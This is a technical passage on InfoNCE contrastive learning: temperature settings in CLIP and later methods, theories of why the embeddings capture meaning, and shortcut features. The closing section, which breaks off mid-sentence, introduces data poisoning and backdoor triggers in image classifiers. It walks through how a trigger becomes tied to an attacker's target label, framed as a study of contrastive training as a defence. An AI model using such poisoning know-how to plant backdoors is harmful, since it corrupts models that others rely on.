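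The best temperature can differ between studies even on the same data set, such as ImageNet-100. Wang and Isola got 72.8% accuracy there at τ = 0.07 from a MoCo encoder with 16,384 negatives, against 64.1% at both 0.01 and 1, and 39.0% at 5. Wang and Liu's encoders did best at 0.2 or 0.3. Accuracy changes little across the middle of the range and drops steeply at the ends, so a temperature copied from another study is usually tolerable but seldom optimal.

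### CLIP's learned temperature

CLIP avoids a hyperparameter search for τ by training it along with the network's weights. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) train a number t and multiply every cosine similarity by eᵗ, so 1/τ = eᵗ. This keeps τ positive, and a step of a given size in t changes τ by the same proportion whatever its current value.

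To see where training takes t, write the loss for one anchor as

L = log Σ_k exp((s_k − s₊)/τ)

with the sum over all candidates, including the positive. Differentiating gives

∂L/∂t = (s_avg − s₊)/τ

where s_avg = Σ_k p_k s_k is the average similarity weighted by the softmax probabilities. Gradient descent therefore lowers τ whenever the positive's similarity is above this average. In the worked example with similarities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 and −0.2, s_avg is 0.771 at τ = 0.1, and the gradient is −0.29.

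If the positive ranks first, it is always above the average, and the loss keeps falling as τ approaches zero. Only anchors whose positive loses to some negative pull τ back up. Suppose each image has one wrong caption to beat, and the right caption's similarity is 0.1 higher in a fraction *a* of cases and 0.1 lower in the rest. The average loss is lowest at

τ = 0.1 / ln(a/(1 − a))

which is 0.046 when the encoder gets 90% of the captions right, 0.022 at 99% and 0.014 at 99.9%. At that temperature, the softmax gives the higher-scoring caption a probability of exactly *a*. So the learned temperature makes the softmax as confident as the encoder is accurate, and it drifts downwards because the encoder improves at matching during training.

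This gradient doesn't measure whether the embeddings suit later tasks. In SimCLR's ImageNet runs, the temperature that gave the best matching accuracy did not give the best linear evaluation result. This mismatch probably matters less for CLIP, because people often use it to match images with captions. In zero-shot classification, CLIP embeds each category name as a caption and assigns an image to the closest caption, without any labelled examples.

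A smaller similarity gap between positives and negatives is also enough at a lower temperature. For a positive to get a probability of 0.9 against 63 equally similar negatives, its similarity must be 0.44 higher than theirs at τ = 0.07, but only 0.06 higher at τ = 0.01. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models trained on batches of 64 image–caption pairs had smaller gaps between true and false pairs at a fixed temperature of 0.01 than at 0.07. The optimal temperature in the formula above is proportional to the gap, so smaller gaps in turn favour a lower learned temperature.

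Radford and colleagues stopped the drift by capping 1/τ at 100, which they found necessary for stable training. They don't explain the instability, but the gradient suggests a cause. When the softmax gives a positive pair a probability near zero, the gradient with respect to that pair's similarity approaches 1/τ in magnitude, which is 14 at the starting temperature and 100 at the cap. Many web captions fit their images poorly, so a few such pairs are always present, and without a cap their gradients could grow much larger.

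Training does not always reach the cap. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) lists final values of 1/τ between 57 and 92 (τ between 0.011 and 0.018) for 48 models trained on 3 million or 12 million pairs. With the smallest image encoder and 12 million pairs, replacing the smallest text encoder with the largest raised 1/τ from 71 to 92. In a separate set of runs, stronger weight decay on that large text encoder lowered 1/τ from 89.7 to 82.2, and dropout, which switches off random units, lowered it to 80.3. Plausibly, a large text encoder partly memorises the training captions, which makes matching more certain on the training data and lowers τ without the model learning anything more general. All these temperatures are close to the 0.01 at which Mager and colleagues saw the outputs of two encoders move into separate regions.

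Kim and Kim raise another objection to learning τ. In their two-candidate example, where the positive has similarity C and the negative has similarity −C, the gradient with respect to t is zero when C = 0, however bad the temperature is. Similarities are often near zero at the start of training. But the gradient with respect to C is not zero there, so the encoder starts to separate the two candidates, and the gradient with respect to t soon becomes nonzero. The success of CLIP suggests that this delay does little harm.

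### A temperature and a bias

SigLIP, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2023, also learns its temperature, but it uses the two-way noise-contrastive loss instead of the softmax. The loss for one image–caption pair is

−log σ( y (s/τ + b) )

where σ is the logistic function, y is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and b is a learned number called the bias. No pair's loss depends on the others, so the program does not need to sum over all the candidates.

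SigLIP's loss includes a bias b because false pairs vastly outnumber true ones. Most similarities are near zero at the start of training, so without a bias each pair would get a probability of 0.5. The total push on an image from 4,095 wrong captions would then be about 4,000 times as strong as the pull towards its own caption. SigLIP starts at b = −10 and τ = 0.1, so every pair starts with a probability of about 0.00005 and the 4,095 pushes add up to only 0.19 of the pull. The gradient with respect to b is the sum of the predicted probabilities minus the number of true pairs, so b settles where the two are equal. The logistic loss in SimCLR's comparison had a temperature but no bias, which may be one reason it performed so poorly without mining.

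### Changing τ during training

The temperature can also follow a schedule instead of staying constant. In an early example, *CAPT* (2020), a method for pretraining language models, τ follows an inverted triangle, falling and then rising during training. The rationale was that the best τ keeps changing as the encoder improves, and that the gradient's size is roughly proportional to 1/τ.

Kukleva and colleagues (2023) designed a schedule for data in which some classes are rare. Their temperature moves up and down along a cosine curve:

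τ(t) = τ_min + (τ_max − τ_min) (1 + cos(2πt/T)) / 2

where T is the length of one cycle. In a batch of 256 images, a class that makes up 10% of the data has about 26 members, and one that makes up 0.1% usually has none. A low temperature separates individual images, which keeps the few examples of a rare class from disappearing into a larger group but also breaks up the common classes. A high temperature lets groups form. Alternating between them is meant to give the encoder some of both.

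It is less clear whether the schedule helps outside that setting. In *TeMo*, Duka, Schiele and colleagues (2026) adapted it to CLIP-style training, cycling τ between 0.01 and 0.05 five times. For an image encoder trained on 12 million pairs, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 38.9% with the schedule and 35.5% with τ fixed at 0.01. On 3 million pairs, the gain was about one percentage point, and retrieving images from captions improved with one encoder but got worse with another.

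Theory offers a guarantee for one kind of schedule, though a limited one. *Asymptotic and Finite-Time Guarantees for Langevin-Based Temperature Annealing in InfoNCE* treats the embeddings as points that move on a surface such as the sphere, following the gradient of the loss plus random noise that shrinks with the temperature. Let the temperature fall as

τ(t) = 1 / (c ln(t + K))

with K a constant. If c is small enough, the embeddings converge to a global minimum of the loss in the limit τ → 0. If c is larger than a critical value, which depends on the highest barrier between the loss's valleys, some starting points can leave the embeddings in a worse minimum for good.

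Because a logarithm grows extremely slowly, with c = 1 and K negligible, τ would take about 22,000 units of time to reach 0.1 and about 485 million to reach 0.05. The paper acknowledges that nobody can compute the critical rate for a deep network, and notes that faster schedules work in practice. The minimum is also a weak goal, since even a constant encoder reaches it in that limit. The theorem is therefore about solving the matching task and gives little information about how useful the embeddings are.

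### A temperature for each pair

Zhang and colleagues kept their two temperatures constant throughout training. Other schemes compute τ from the embeddings. In 2023, Huang and colleagues made the temperature depend on how well positive pairs are currently aligned, while Manna and colleagues gave every pair its own temperature, a cosine function of its similarity.

TeMo, from September 2026, belongs to the second kind. Duka and colleagues rescale the similarity s to lie between 0 and 1 and set

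τ(s) = 0.01 + 0.04 √((1 + s)/2)

so τ is 0.01 for opposite embeddings, 0.038 at right angles and 0.05 for identical ones. Similar pairs get a higher temperature, which softens the push on negatives that may share the anchor's meaning. The full method also adds an image–image loss and a caption–caption loss, with paraphrases serving as the second view of each caption. It starts from ordinary InfoNCE at a fixed temperature, and shifts to the per-pair versions as training goes on. The weights are (1 − t)² and t², where t runs from 0 to 1.

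The next table compares versions of a ResNet-50 image encoder trained on 3 million pairs. The retrieval column gives the percentage of MSCOCO test captions for which the model ranked the right image first. The other columns give zero-shot accuracy.

| Method | τ | Retrieval | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 0.01 | 21.6 | 53.8 | 25.1 | 30.7 |
| Cosine schedule | 0.01 to 0.05 | 22.0 | 51.6 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
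| Manna and colleagues' method, adapted | Per pair | 19.4 | 57.0 | 33.3 | – |
| TeMo | 0.01 to 0.05, per pair | 23.3 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Temperature explains only part of TeMo's gains. When Duka and colleagues added the image–image and caption–caption losses at a fixed temperature, ImageNet accuracy rose from 30.7% to 36.7%, nearly nine-tenths of the full gain. Over 17 classification data sets, those losses alone raised the average from 22.5% to 24.5%, and full TeMo reached 27.0%. The temperatures matter more for retrieval, where the extra losses at a fixed temperature lowered the score to 20.7%. But using only the per-pair temperatures from the first step was worse still, at 18.3%. Duka and colleagues suggest that softening the push on close negatives does harm before the embedding space has taken shape.

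The baseline is also a concern because InfoNCE ran at a temperature of 0.01, while most of TeMo's pairs have temperatures about four times as high. The comparison has no InfoNCE run at a fixed 0.04 or 0.05. Duka and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they trained on at most 12 million pairs with batches of up to 4,096, far below CLIP's scale. On the 12 million pairs, TeMo reached 41.8% on ImageNet, against 39.8% for SLIP, which adds an image–image loss to CLIP and learns a single temperature.

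### Removing the temperature

A temperature that depends only on a pair's own similarity amounts to replacing the straight line s/τ with a curve. Kim and Kim (2025) choose a curve with no τ in it. Their argument starts from the limited range of s/τ. They treat (1 + s)/2 as if it were a probability and take its log-odds:

score = ln( (1 + s)/(1 − s) ) = 2 arctanh(s)

The log-odds run from minus infinity to infinity as s goes from −1 to 1. In the paper's example, where the positive pair has similarity C and the negative pairs have similarity −C, the gradient vanishes only at C = 1, whatever the number of negatives. Multiplying the log-odds by any constant above 0.5 would preserve these properties, so using a multiplier of one is still a kind of fixed temperature setting.

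They tested the replacement on five small benchmarks. On Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR and classified images by their nearest neighbours. On CiteSeer, a network of scientific papers, they predicted each paper's subject. On CIFAR-10, they tried to detect images from a category left out of training, and measured performance by the area under the ROC curve.

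| Task | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | No τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, accuracy | 80.69 | 84.43 | 83.75 | 82.27 | 84.65 |
| CiteSeer, F1 score | 58.94 | 62.50 | 67.33 | 67.05 | 67.95 |
| CIFAR-10 anomalies | 96.90 | 97.22 | 97.18 | 97.01 | 97.28 |

The remaining two, on reducing gender bias in a language model and on film recommendation, gave similar gains over the published temperature. On Imagenette and CiteSeer, the advantage over the best τ is within a standard deviation of repeated runs. More usefully, the method matched a tuned temperature on three quite different tasks without tuning, whereas a wrong choice of τ lowered scores by up to nine points.

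The log-odds score may work less well with large batches. To give the positive a probability of 0.9 against 4,095 negatives at similarity 0, it needs a positive similarity of 0.99995, while s/τ at τ = 0.07 needs only 0.74. These experiments used batches of 16 to 512 examples, so they don't test whether requiring such close alignment causes problems.

### The largest negative similarities

Erol and colleagues (June 2026) object to what the softmax assumes about the nearest negatives. InfoNCE can be read as a contest in which each candidate's similarity receives random noise and the candidate with the highest total wins. The loss is the negative log-probability that the positive wins. The softmax formula gives this probability exactly if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale τ. Under that assumption, only differences in similarity matter, so an advantage of 0.05 has the same effect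 at a similarity of 0.1 as at 0.9.

With many candidates, the highest-scoring one depends on the upper tail of the scores. By a theorem from extreme-value theory, the maximum of many random draws, suitably rescaled, can follow only three types of distribution if it converges. One is the Gumbel type. Another, the Weibull type, describes quantities that approach a finite upper limit, as cosine similarity does at 1. In that case, what matters is the ratio between shortfalls, 1 − s. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore counts for as much as going from 0 to 0.5, since both halve the shortfall.

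Erol and colleagues note that a finite limit alone does not guarantee the Weibull type, so they checked. They fitted a tail distribution to the highest negative similarities of a trained encoder and got a shape parameter of −0.39; a negative value indicates a finite limit. They then fitted a blend of the straight-line score and a shortfall score to data from encoders trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. The best blend gave the shortfall score a weight between 0.33 and 0.50. On held-out batches, it raised the typical probability of the positive by 25% to 43%.

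Their loss, WEINCE, uses such a blend for training:

score = (1 − λ) s/τ − λ γ ln(1 − s)

The program estimates λ and γ for each anchor from its nearest negatives. The weight λ grows when the closest negative's similarity is near 1 and the tail looks more like a Weibull than a Gumbel distribution. At λ = 0, the loss reduces to InfoNCE. The method still needs τ and adds several settings that control the estimates. The extra computation slowed training by less than 1%.

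We can compare these proposals by how fast each score rises with s. For ordinary InfoNCE this rate is 1/τ at every s, so the reciprocal of the rate gives a local temperature for any score function.

| Similarity | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeMo | 0.038 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.062 |
| Kim and Kim | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| Shortfall score alone, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

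Kim and Kim's curve and the shortfall score nearly coincide near 1, although the arguments for them have little in common. Both get sharper for the closest candidates, while TeMo gets softer. This difference reflects an old disagreement over hard negatives. TeMo is based on the view that very similar negatives are likely to share the anchor's meaning, whereas under the extreme-value argument they are the comparisons that matter most. Neither Duka and colleagues nor Erol and colleagues tested the opposite approach.

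WEINCE improved linear evaluation in most of Erol and colleagues' runs, with SimCLR as the baseline:

| Data set | Encoder | InfoNCE | WEINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 51.2% | 56.0% |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 25.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Small vision transformer | 33.1% | 36.5% |

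On a standard test of sentence similarity, the correlation between SimCSE's scores and human ratings rose from 71.7 to 76.4 on a scale of 100. The image results all come from small data sets or from a version of ImageNet with thumbnail-sized images. The baseline used a temperature of 0.5, while Wang and Liu got their best results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 0.2 or 0.3. Ordinary InfoNCE with a better-chosen temperature might therefore give some of the same gain.

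## Why the embeddings capture meaning

Linear evaluation shows that a contrastive encoder puts dogs near other dogs, although it was trained without labels. The loss alone can't explain this because, as Wang and Liu describe, it stays the same if two photographs swap positions on the sphere along with their augmented copies.

Suppose photographs of two dogs are embedded at 0° and 30° on a circle and photographs of two bicycles at 180° and 210°, with both views of each photograph at the same point. At τ = 0.1, each anchor has a loss of 0.42, nearly all of it from the photograph 30° away. If the second dog and the first bicycle trade places, the photographs still occupy the same four points, so the loss, alignment and uniformity don't change. But a straight line can no longer separate the dogs from the bicycles, because the two dogs now lie opposite each other, as do the two bicycles.

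Training usually finds something like the first arrangement. Wang and Liu attribute this to heavy augmentation and the "strong abstraction ability" of convolutional networks. Others point to overlap between the views of different photographs, or argue that the loss recovers the hidden factors that generated the data.

### What augmentation removes

An augmentation changes which features help with matching. Colour distortion, for example, makes tint an unreliable clue.

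Chen and colleagues tested this for SimCLR by cropping every image and then applying one or two further transformations to only one of the two views. No single transformation gave good embeddings, even though the network could match the views almost perfectly. Combining transformations made the matching harder and the embeddings much better, and random cropping with colour distortion worked best. Colour distortion probably helps because crops of one photograph usually have similar colours. Histograms of pixel intensity were enough to tell the photographs apart, so a network trained on crops alone can solve the task without recognising any object.

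"A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations" varied the strength of the colour distortion and compared SimCLR's linear evaluation accuracy on ImageNet with that of a supervised network trained with the same augmentations.

| Augmentation | SimCLR | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion, strength 1/8 | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| Strength 1/4 | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| Strength 1/2 | 62.6% | 76.5% |
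| Strength 1 | 63.2% | 75.7% |
| Strength 1 with blur | 64.5% | 75.4% |
| AutoAugment | 61.1% | 77.1% |

Stronger distortion helped the contrastive encoder but hurt the supervised one. AutoAugment, a policy found by a search that used supervised training, worked best for the supervised network but was worse for SimCLR than simple cropping with strong colour distortion. A supervised network can learn from labels how much colour matters, while a contrastive encoder can learn this only from the augmentations.

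The choice of augmentations therefore brings human knowledge into a method that uses no labels. Lee (2025), in *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives*, calls it a type of supervision. People use colour distortion because a dog with a green tint is still a dog, but it would be a poor choice for sorting ripe fruit from unripe.

Augmentation still doesn't rule out the swapped arrangement, because all the copies of a photograph move together in the swap. The bad arrangement is therefore exactly as insensitive to cropping and colour as the good one.

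### What the projection head throws away

If training removes everything that augmentation changes, it will also remove information that later tasks need. SimCLR partly avoids this by discarding the projection head after training and using the encoder's output *h*. In Chen and colleagues' tests, *h* scored more than 10 points higher in linear evaluation than the head's output *z*.

They suspected that the head removes information about the augmentations and that *h* keeps it. To check, they added rotation, noise or an edge-detecting (Sobel) filter to the training augmentations, then trained small networks to predict from *h* or *z* how the image had been altered. Both vectors had 2,048 numbers, so their size can't explain a difference in accuracy.

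| What the small network predicts | Chance | From *h* | From *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |

The head removed practically all information about rotation and most information about noise and filtering. But whether an image was greyscale could still be predicted from *z* nearly every time, so even *z* keeps some information that the augmentations change.

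These results limit what any theory of the loss can explain. The theories describe the best arrangement of *z*, but people use *h*, which the loss shapes only through the head.

### Views that several photographs share

A tight crop of brown fur could come from many photographs of dogs but few of bicycles. If the encoder has to place this crop near other crops of two different dogs, the embeddings of the two dogs should end up near each other, even though the loss treats them as negatives.

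Cheng, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding InfoNCE*, turn this idea into a calculation. They describe augmentation by a transition matrix A, where A_ki is the probability that augmenting photograph k produces view i. For any two views i and j, averaging over photographs gives two numbers:

c₁ = E[A_i A_j] and c₂ = E[A_i] E[A_j]

Let c₁ be the probability that two augmentations of one photograph give i and then j, and c₂ the same probability when the augmentations come from two photographs drawn independently. With the equal-push loss at λ = 1, training pulls views i and j together in proportion to c₁ − c₂, or pushes them apart if the difference is negative. This difference is the covariance between the two views' columns of the matrix.

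For example, a dataset might contain three equally common photographs, of a spaniel, a terrier and a bicycle. Augmenting either dog photograph gives a wide view of that dog 60% of the time and a close-up of fur, identical for both dogs, 40% of the time. Augmenting the bicycle photograph always gives a wheel.

| Pair of views | c₁ | c₂ | c₁ − c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel and fur | 0.080 | 0.053 | +0.027 |
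| Spaniel and terrier | 0 | 0.040 | −0.040 |
| Spaniel and wheel | 0 | 0.067 | −0.067 |

The loss directly pushes the two dogs apart, but it also draws both towards the fur and away from the wheel. The loss is lowest when all three dog views are at one point and the wheel is at the opposite point.

For InfoNCE with n candidates, Cheng and colleagues find that training drives the softmax probability for two views towards a fixed target:

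c₁ / (c₁ + (n − 1) c₂)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by c₂ gives r/(r + n − 1), where r = c₁/c₂ is the density ratio from the Bayes' rule derivation. This target is the result of that derivation with each negative's ratio replaced by its average, 1.

They tested the formula on a synthetic problem with three kinds of view. The largest predicted probability was 0.00122 and the measured one was 0.00115, which they describe as a close match. But the predictions imply about 1,000 candidates, so even unrelated views would get a probability of about 0.001. Above that baseline, the predicted effect was 0.00022 and the measured effect was 0.00015. Most of the other entries fit better, and the direction of the effect was right in nearly every case, but the experiment supports the formula only roughly.

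This explanation depends on different photographs having some views in common. If two photographs share no views, c₁ is zero for every pair made of one view from each, whether the second photograph shows a dog or a bicycle, and the swap again leaves the loss unchanged.

### How much do views overlap?

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) measured how much augmented views of different CIFAR-10 images overlap. For each class, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of the class's 5,000 images an augmented view came from. The network was more than 99.5% accurate on new augmentations of those images. In practice, augmented views seem to almost always contain enough detail to identify their source, so two photographs of dogs rarely produce the same view.

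This is a serious problem for theories that rely on overlap. A 2021 analysis by HaoChen and colleagues bounds the error of a classifier trained on the embeddings by a fraction whose denominator measures how well shared views connect the photographs. Saunshi and colleagues proved that this denominator is at most about twice the error rate in identifying which photograph a crop came from. If that error rate is 0.5%, the denominator is at most about 0.01, and the bound becomes useless if as few as 1% of crops fail to reveal their class.

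They also proved a general version of the swap. If views of different images never overlap, then for any encoder there is another whose loss is no higher and whose embeddings are nearly useless for a task with two equally common classes. They build this second encoder by shuffling which image gets which embedding. A linear classifier on embeddings with d numbers can divide n images into two groups in only about nᵈ ways, while there are 2ⁿ ways to label them. So when n is much larger than d, a random shuffle almost always produces a labelling that no linear classifier can fit much better than chance. For embeddings of length one, the proof also requires every image to be augmented by the same random procedure, as with ordinary crops and colour shifts.

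A later classifier may not need different photographs to have exactly overlapping views. Lee starts from a supervised objective that pulls each image's embedding towards the average for its class and pushes it away from the nearest other class average. Without labels, Lee replaces the class average with the average over one image's views, which gives a loss much like InfoNCE. On this account, augmentation works when the average embedding of a photograph's views lies near the average for its class, even if no two photographs share a view. Lee trained SimCLR on ImageNet with various transformations added or removed, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two averages were closer. This evidence is partly circular because the encoder being tested produces both averages, and an encoder that groups dogs well will have a small gap between them for that reason alone.

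### What the network contributes

Many arrangements of the embeddings have the same loss, so something else, probably the network, determines which one training produces. To place one spaniel among the bicycles, an encoder has to respond to whatever distinguishes that photograph from those of other spaniels, using the same weights that process every other image.

Saunshi and colleagues isolated this effect in an artificial problem. Each input is a list of numbers, all +1 or −1, and its label depends only on the first few. Augmentation leaves those unchanged and multiplies the rest by a random factor between 0 and 1. The signs don't change, so every view still identifies its input exactly.

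| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the later task |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand, good | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed by hand, bad | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Both constructed encoders reach the lowest possible loss, but one does no better than guessing on the later task. The trained encoder with the highest loss produced the best embeddings. A linear encoder can't recover the signs of the input numbers that augmentation shrinks, so it can bring the two views together only by giving those numbers little weight, which is what the later task needs. Weight decay improved the two-layer network by 15 points at almost the same loss, so the training method matters as well as the network's design.

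Encoders with similar contrastive losses can differ in accuracy, though this is easy to miss on real images. With SimCLR's full set of augmentations, a ResNet, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network without convolutions or attention) had similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 when their losses were similar. When Saunshi and colleagues removed cropping or flipping, the networks differed in accuracy at similar losses. Even with the full set, they found an encoder with a low loss and poor accuracy by adding an adversarial term to the training and slightly changing the ResNet, though ordinary training doesn't find such encoders. On news articles in four topics, an encoder that ignored word order classified about 90% correctly, while a transformer had a low loss but poor accuracy under some augmentations.

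Zaliaduonis and colleagues (2026) compared three CIFAR-10 encoders of about 11 million weights each. The ResNet-18 beat the vision transformer, which beat a plain network that treats an image as an unstructured list of pixels. This order held under three sets of augmentations, and the gaps grew when the researchers removed cropping. The results fit the idea that a network suited to images makes up for what the augmentations leave undetermined, but linear evaluation can't show directly whether the encoders arranged images differently for that reason.

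*A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) shows that encoders with limited capacity recover the groupings that suit the network's design and ignore many other groupings in the data. This would explain how embeddings with far fewer dimensions than the data has clusters can still be useful.

### Shortcut features

A network's architecture can also determine whether training fails. Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 image. The pixels identified the image and survived augmentation, but did not visibly change the picture. The vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their accuracy was close to random guessing. The ResNet apparently did not use the pixels and classified as well as before.

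The pixels are a shortcut, a feature that solves the matching task but isn't useful later. A backdoor trigger is a shortcut that an attacker has added. The density ratio shows why training favours shortcuts. Any feature that both views share has a ratio of roughly one divided by its frequency among the negatives. For a label that covers one ImageNet image in 1,000, the ratio is at most 1,000. For a random 16-bit number attached to each photograph, it is 65,536. In a batch of 4,096, the number alone would identify the right photograph for about 94% of anchors, while the class alone would leave about four other photographs that also match. As the positive's probability P rises, the pull (1 − P)/τ shrinks, and little gradient remains for learning features such as fur and ears.

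Chen, Luo and Li studied this competition with data sets in which they controlled the shortcut. In one, they pasted a handwritten digit over each ImageNet photograph and varied how many different digits they used. In another, they attached a random integer to each image as extra colour channels, identical in both views. A few bits of an easily learned shared feature could suppress the learning of other features, and sometimes prevented it entirely. In natural images, a large object can likewise suppress the learning of smaller ones.

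An embedding can capture several features at once if they are about equally easy to learn. Chen, Luo and Li placed between 1 and 16 handwritten digits of the same size at random on a canvas, trained SimCLR on these canvases, and tested it on canvases with a single digit. Accuracy was 98.9% after training with one or eight digits per canvas, and 96.4% with sixteen.

Colour distortion works by removing one shortcut, which someone must identify first. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) tries to control which features the encoder learns by changing the positive and negative pairs. This did change the features, but when the encoder learned one feature better, it often learned another less well.

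### Recovering the factors behind the data

A more ambitious explanation is that the encoder reverses the process that produced the images. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues proved this in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) for an idealised case that Zaliaduonis and colleagues later built on. In this case, an unknown process turns each hidden point on a sphere into a different image. The point's coordinates are the factors that vary between images, such as an object's position or the lighting. The hidden points are spread evenly over the sphere, and the density of positive partners has the exponential form given earlier.

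With unlimited negatives, the loss is lowest when the distribution of partners implied by the encoder's similarities matches the true one. A sufficiently flexible encoder reaches this match, and the dot products between embeddings then equal those between hidden points, up to a constant factor. Only rotations and reflections of the sphere preserve every dot product, so the embeddings contain the hidden factors, rotated or reflected, and a linear classifier can undo that transformation.

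Here the swap raises the loss. Any two points can form a positive pair, and nearby points do so more often, so moving one dog's embedding in among the bicycles separates it from its most frequent partners. The assumption is, in effect, that views overlap everywhere.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem by mixing ten hidden factors through a random network, training an encoder on the output, and measuring how much of the factors' variance a linear regression could predict from the embeddings. The regression predicted 99.4% when all the assumptions held. In eleven settings that broke at least one assumption, it predicted 98.1% to 99.9%, compared with 62% to 68% for a regression on the raw inputs. The encoder failed to recover the factors when the hidden points were more tightly clustered than the positive pairs, since a positive then looks no different from a negative.

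This robustness does not extend to factors that never change between views. Zaliaduonis and colleagues ran a similar test with hidden points on an ordinary sphere. When all coordinates varied, the regression explained at least 99% of the variance for each of five generating processes. When they held one coordinate fixed within each positive pair, the explained variance fell to between 5% and 25% for four of the processes. For the fifth it fell to 72%, with large differences between runs. The encoder can lower its loss by slightly shrinking the coordinates that vary, which brings positive pairs closer while barely affecting the overall spread.

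With the corrected loss, recovery was between 60% and 65% for all five processes, a large gain for the four that had collapsed but a drop for the fifth. An encoder built to mirror the inverse of the generating process reached at least 88% with the ordinary loss. Nobody knows the inverse process for photographs, so this result is an upper limit on what a well-chosen encoder design can achieve.

Real augmentations lie between these cases. As Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, point out, they leave an object's class alone, change its sharpness moderately, and change other factors drastically, because a crop can keep only a small part of the image. Their modified loss, AnInfoNCE, replaces the similarity score with a weighted squared distance:

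score = −Σ_i w_i (z_i − z′_i)²

The modified loss gives each coordinate a positive weight w_i, which is learned during training. Coordinates that augmentation barely changes should get large weights, and those it changes a lot should get small ones, so the encoder can keep a variable factor without greatly increasing the loss. If every weight equals 1/(2τ), the loss is ordinary InfoNCE on unit vectors. Rusak and colleagues proved that the modified loss recovers the hidden factors even when augmentation changes them by different amounts, up to rotations among factors that it changes equally.

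On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, AnInfoNCE recovered more of the information that ordinary training loses, but linear evaluation accuracy fell. If InfoNCE worked well because it recovers the hidden factors, better recovery should have improved the embeddings. Classification seems to benefit when the encoder loses some of these factors. The missing information hurts other tasks, though, and Rusak and colleagues link it to the trouble CLIP-based systems have with low-level vision and with matching attributes to objects.

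### Searching with the embeddings

Many people use embeddings for search, not classification. A program embeds a query and returns the stored items with the highest cosine similarity. In *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, Whiteley (2026) asks what a low loss implies for such a search on new data.

Whiteley's July 2026 analysis compares two randomised searches over the same unseen items. The learned search picks an item with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), and the ideal search picks one with probability proportional to the density ratio between query and item. With M negatives, the InfoNCE loss minus log M differs from the cross-entropy between the two searches over M items by an amount that shrinks like 1/M. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the learned search towards the ideal one. Whiteley also shows that the loss approaches its large-M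 limit at the rate 1/M, faster than the 1/√M rate given by Wang and Isola, so quadrupling the negatives cuts the error to about a quarter.

Training uses a finite sample, so Whiteley also bounds how much higher the loss can be on new data. An earlier bound by Arora and colleagues contains a factor that grows like √M, where M is the number of negatives. Whiteley's bound levels off as M grows, provided that the embeddings change smoothly with the network's weights. This is consistent with the experience that using many negatives does no harm.

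The guarantee about search is weak at common temperatures. Its error is at most

4 E[r²]/(τM) + log(1 + e^(2/τ)/M)

where r is the density ratio for two independent draws from the data. With SimCLR's 8,190 negatives, the second term is 0.007 at τ = 0.5 but 11 at τ = 0.1, more than the entire loss of a random guess. The first term is large when views rarely overlap. For 1.28 million photographs with no views in common, E[r²] is about 1.28 million, and the term is about 1,250 at τ = 0.5.

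The quality of the ideal search also depends on the positive pairs that define it. If a photograph of a spaniel shares no views with any other photograph, the ideal search gives every other photograph a probability of zero, so it ranks a second spaniel no higher than a bicycle.

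## Contrastive training as a defence against poisoned labels

In data poisoning, an attacker puts altered examples in a training set to make the trained model misbehave in a chosen way. One result is a backdoor, where the model works normally until an input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. A trigger can be a small coloured square, a faint pattern over the whole image or a slight warping of it. For a classifier, researchers usually report clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unmarked images, and attack success, which is the percentage of marked images from other classes that it assigns to the attacker's target class.

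Contrastive training does not use labels, and researchers have applied it as a defence against poisoned ones. How well it works depends on whether the poison acts through the labels and how much of the trigger the encoder retains.

### How a trigger becomes tied to a label

Suppose an attacker adds a small square to 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, about 278 from each of the nine classes other than trucks, and relabels them all as trucks. A network that ignores the square cannot distinguish the 278 relabelled dogs from the other dogs in the 5,000. Its best prediction for any dog is therefore 94.4% dog and 5.6% truck, which gives an average loss of 0.21. A network that detects the square can bring the loss to zero, because every image with a square has the label "truck". Supervised training therefore teaches the network to detect the square and predict "truck" even when the image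 shows a dog's fur and ears.

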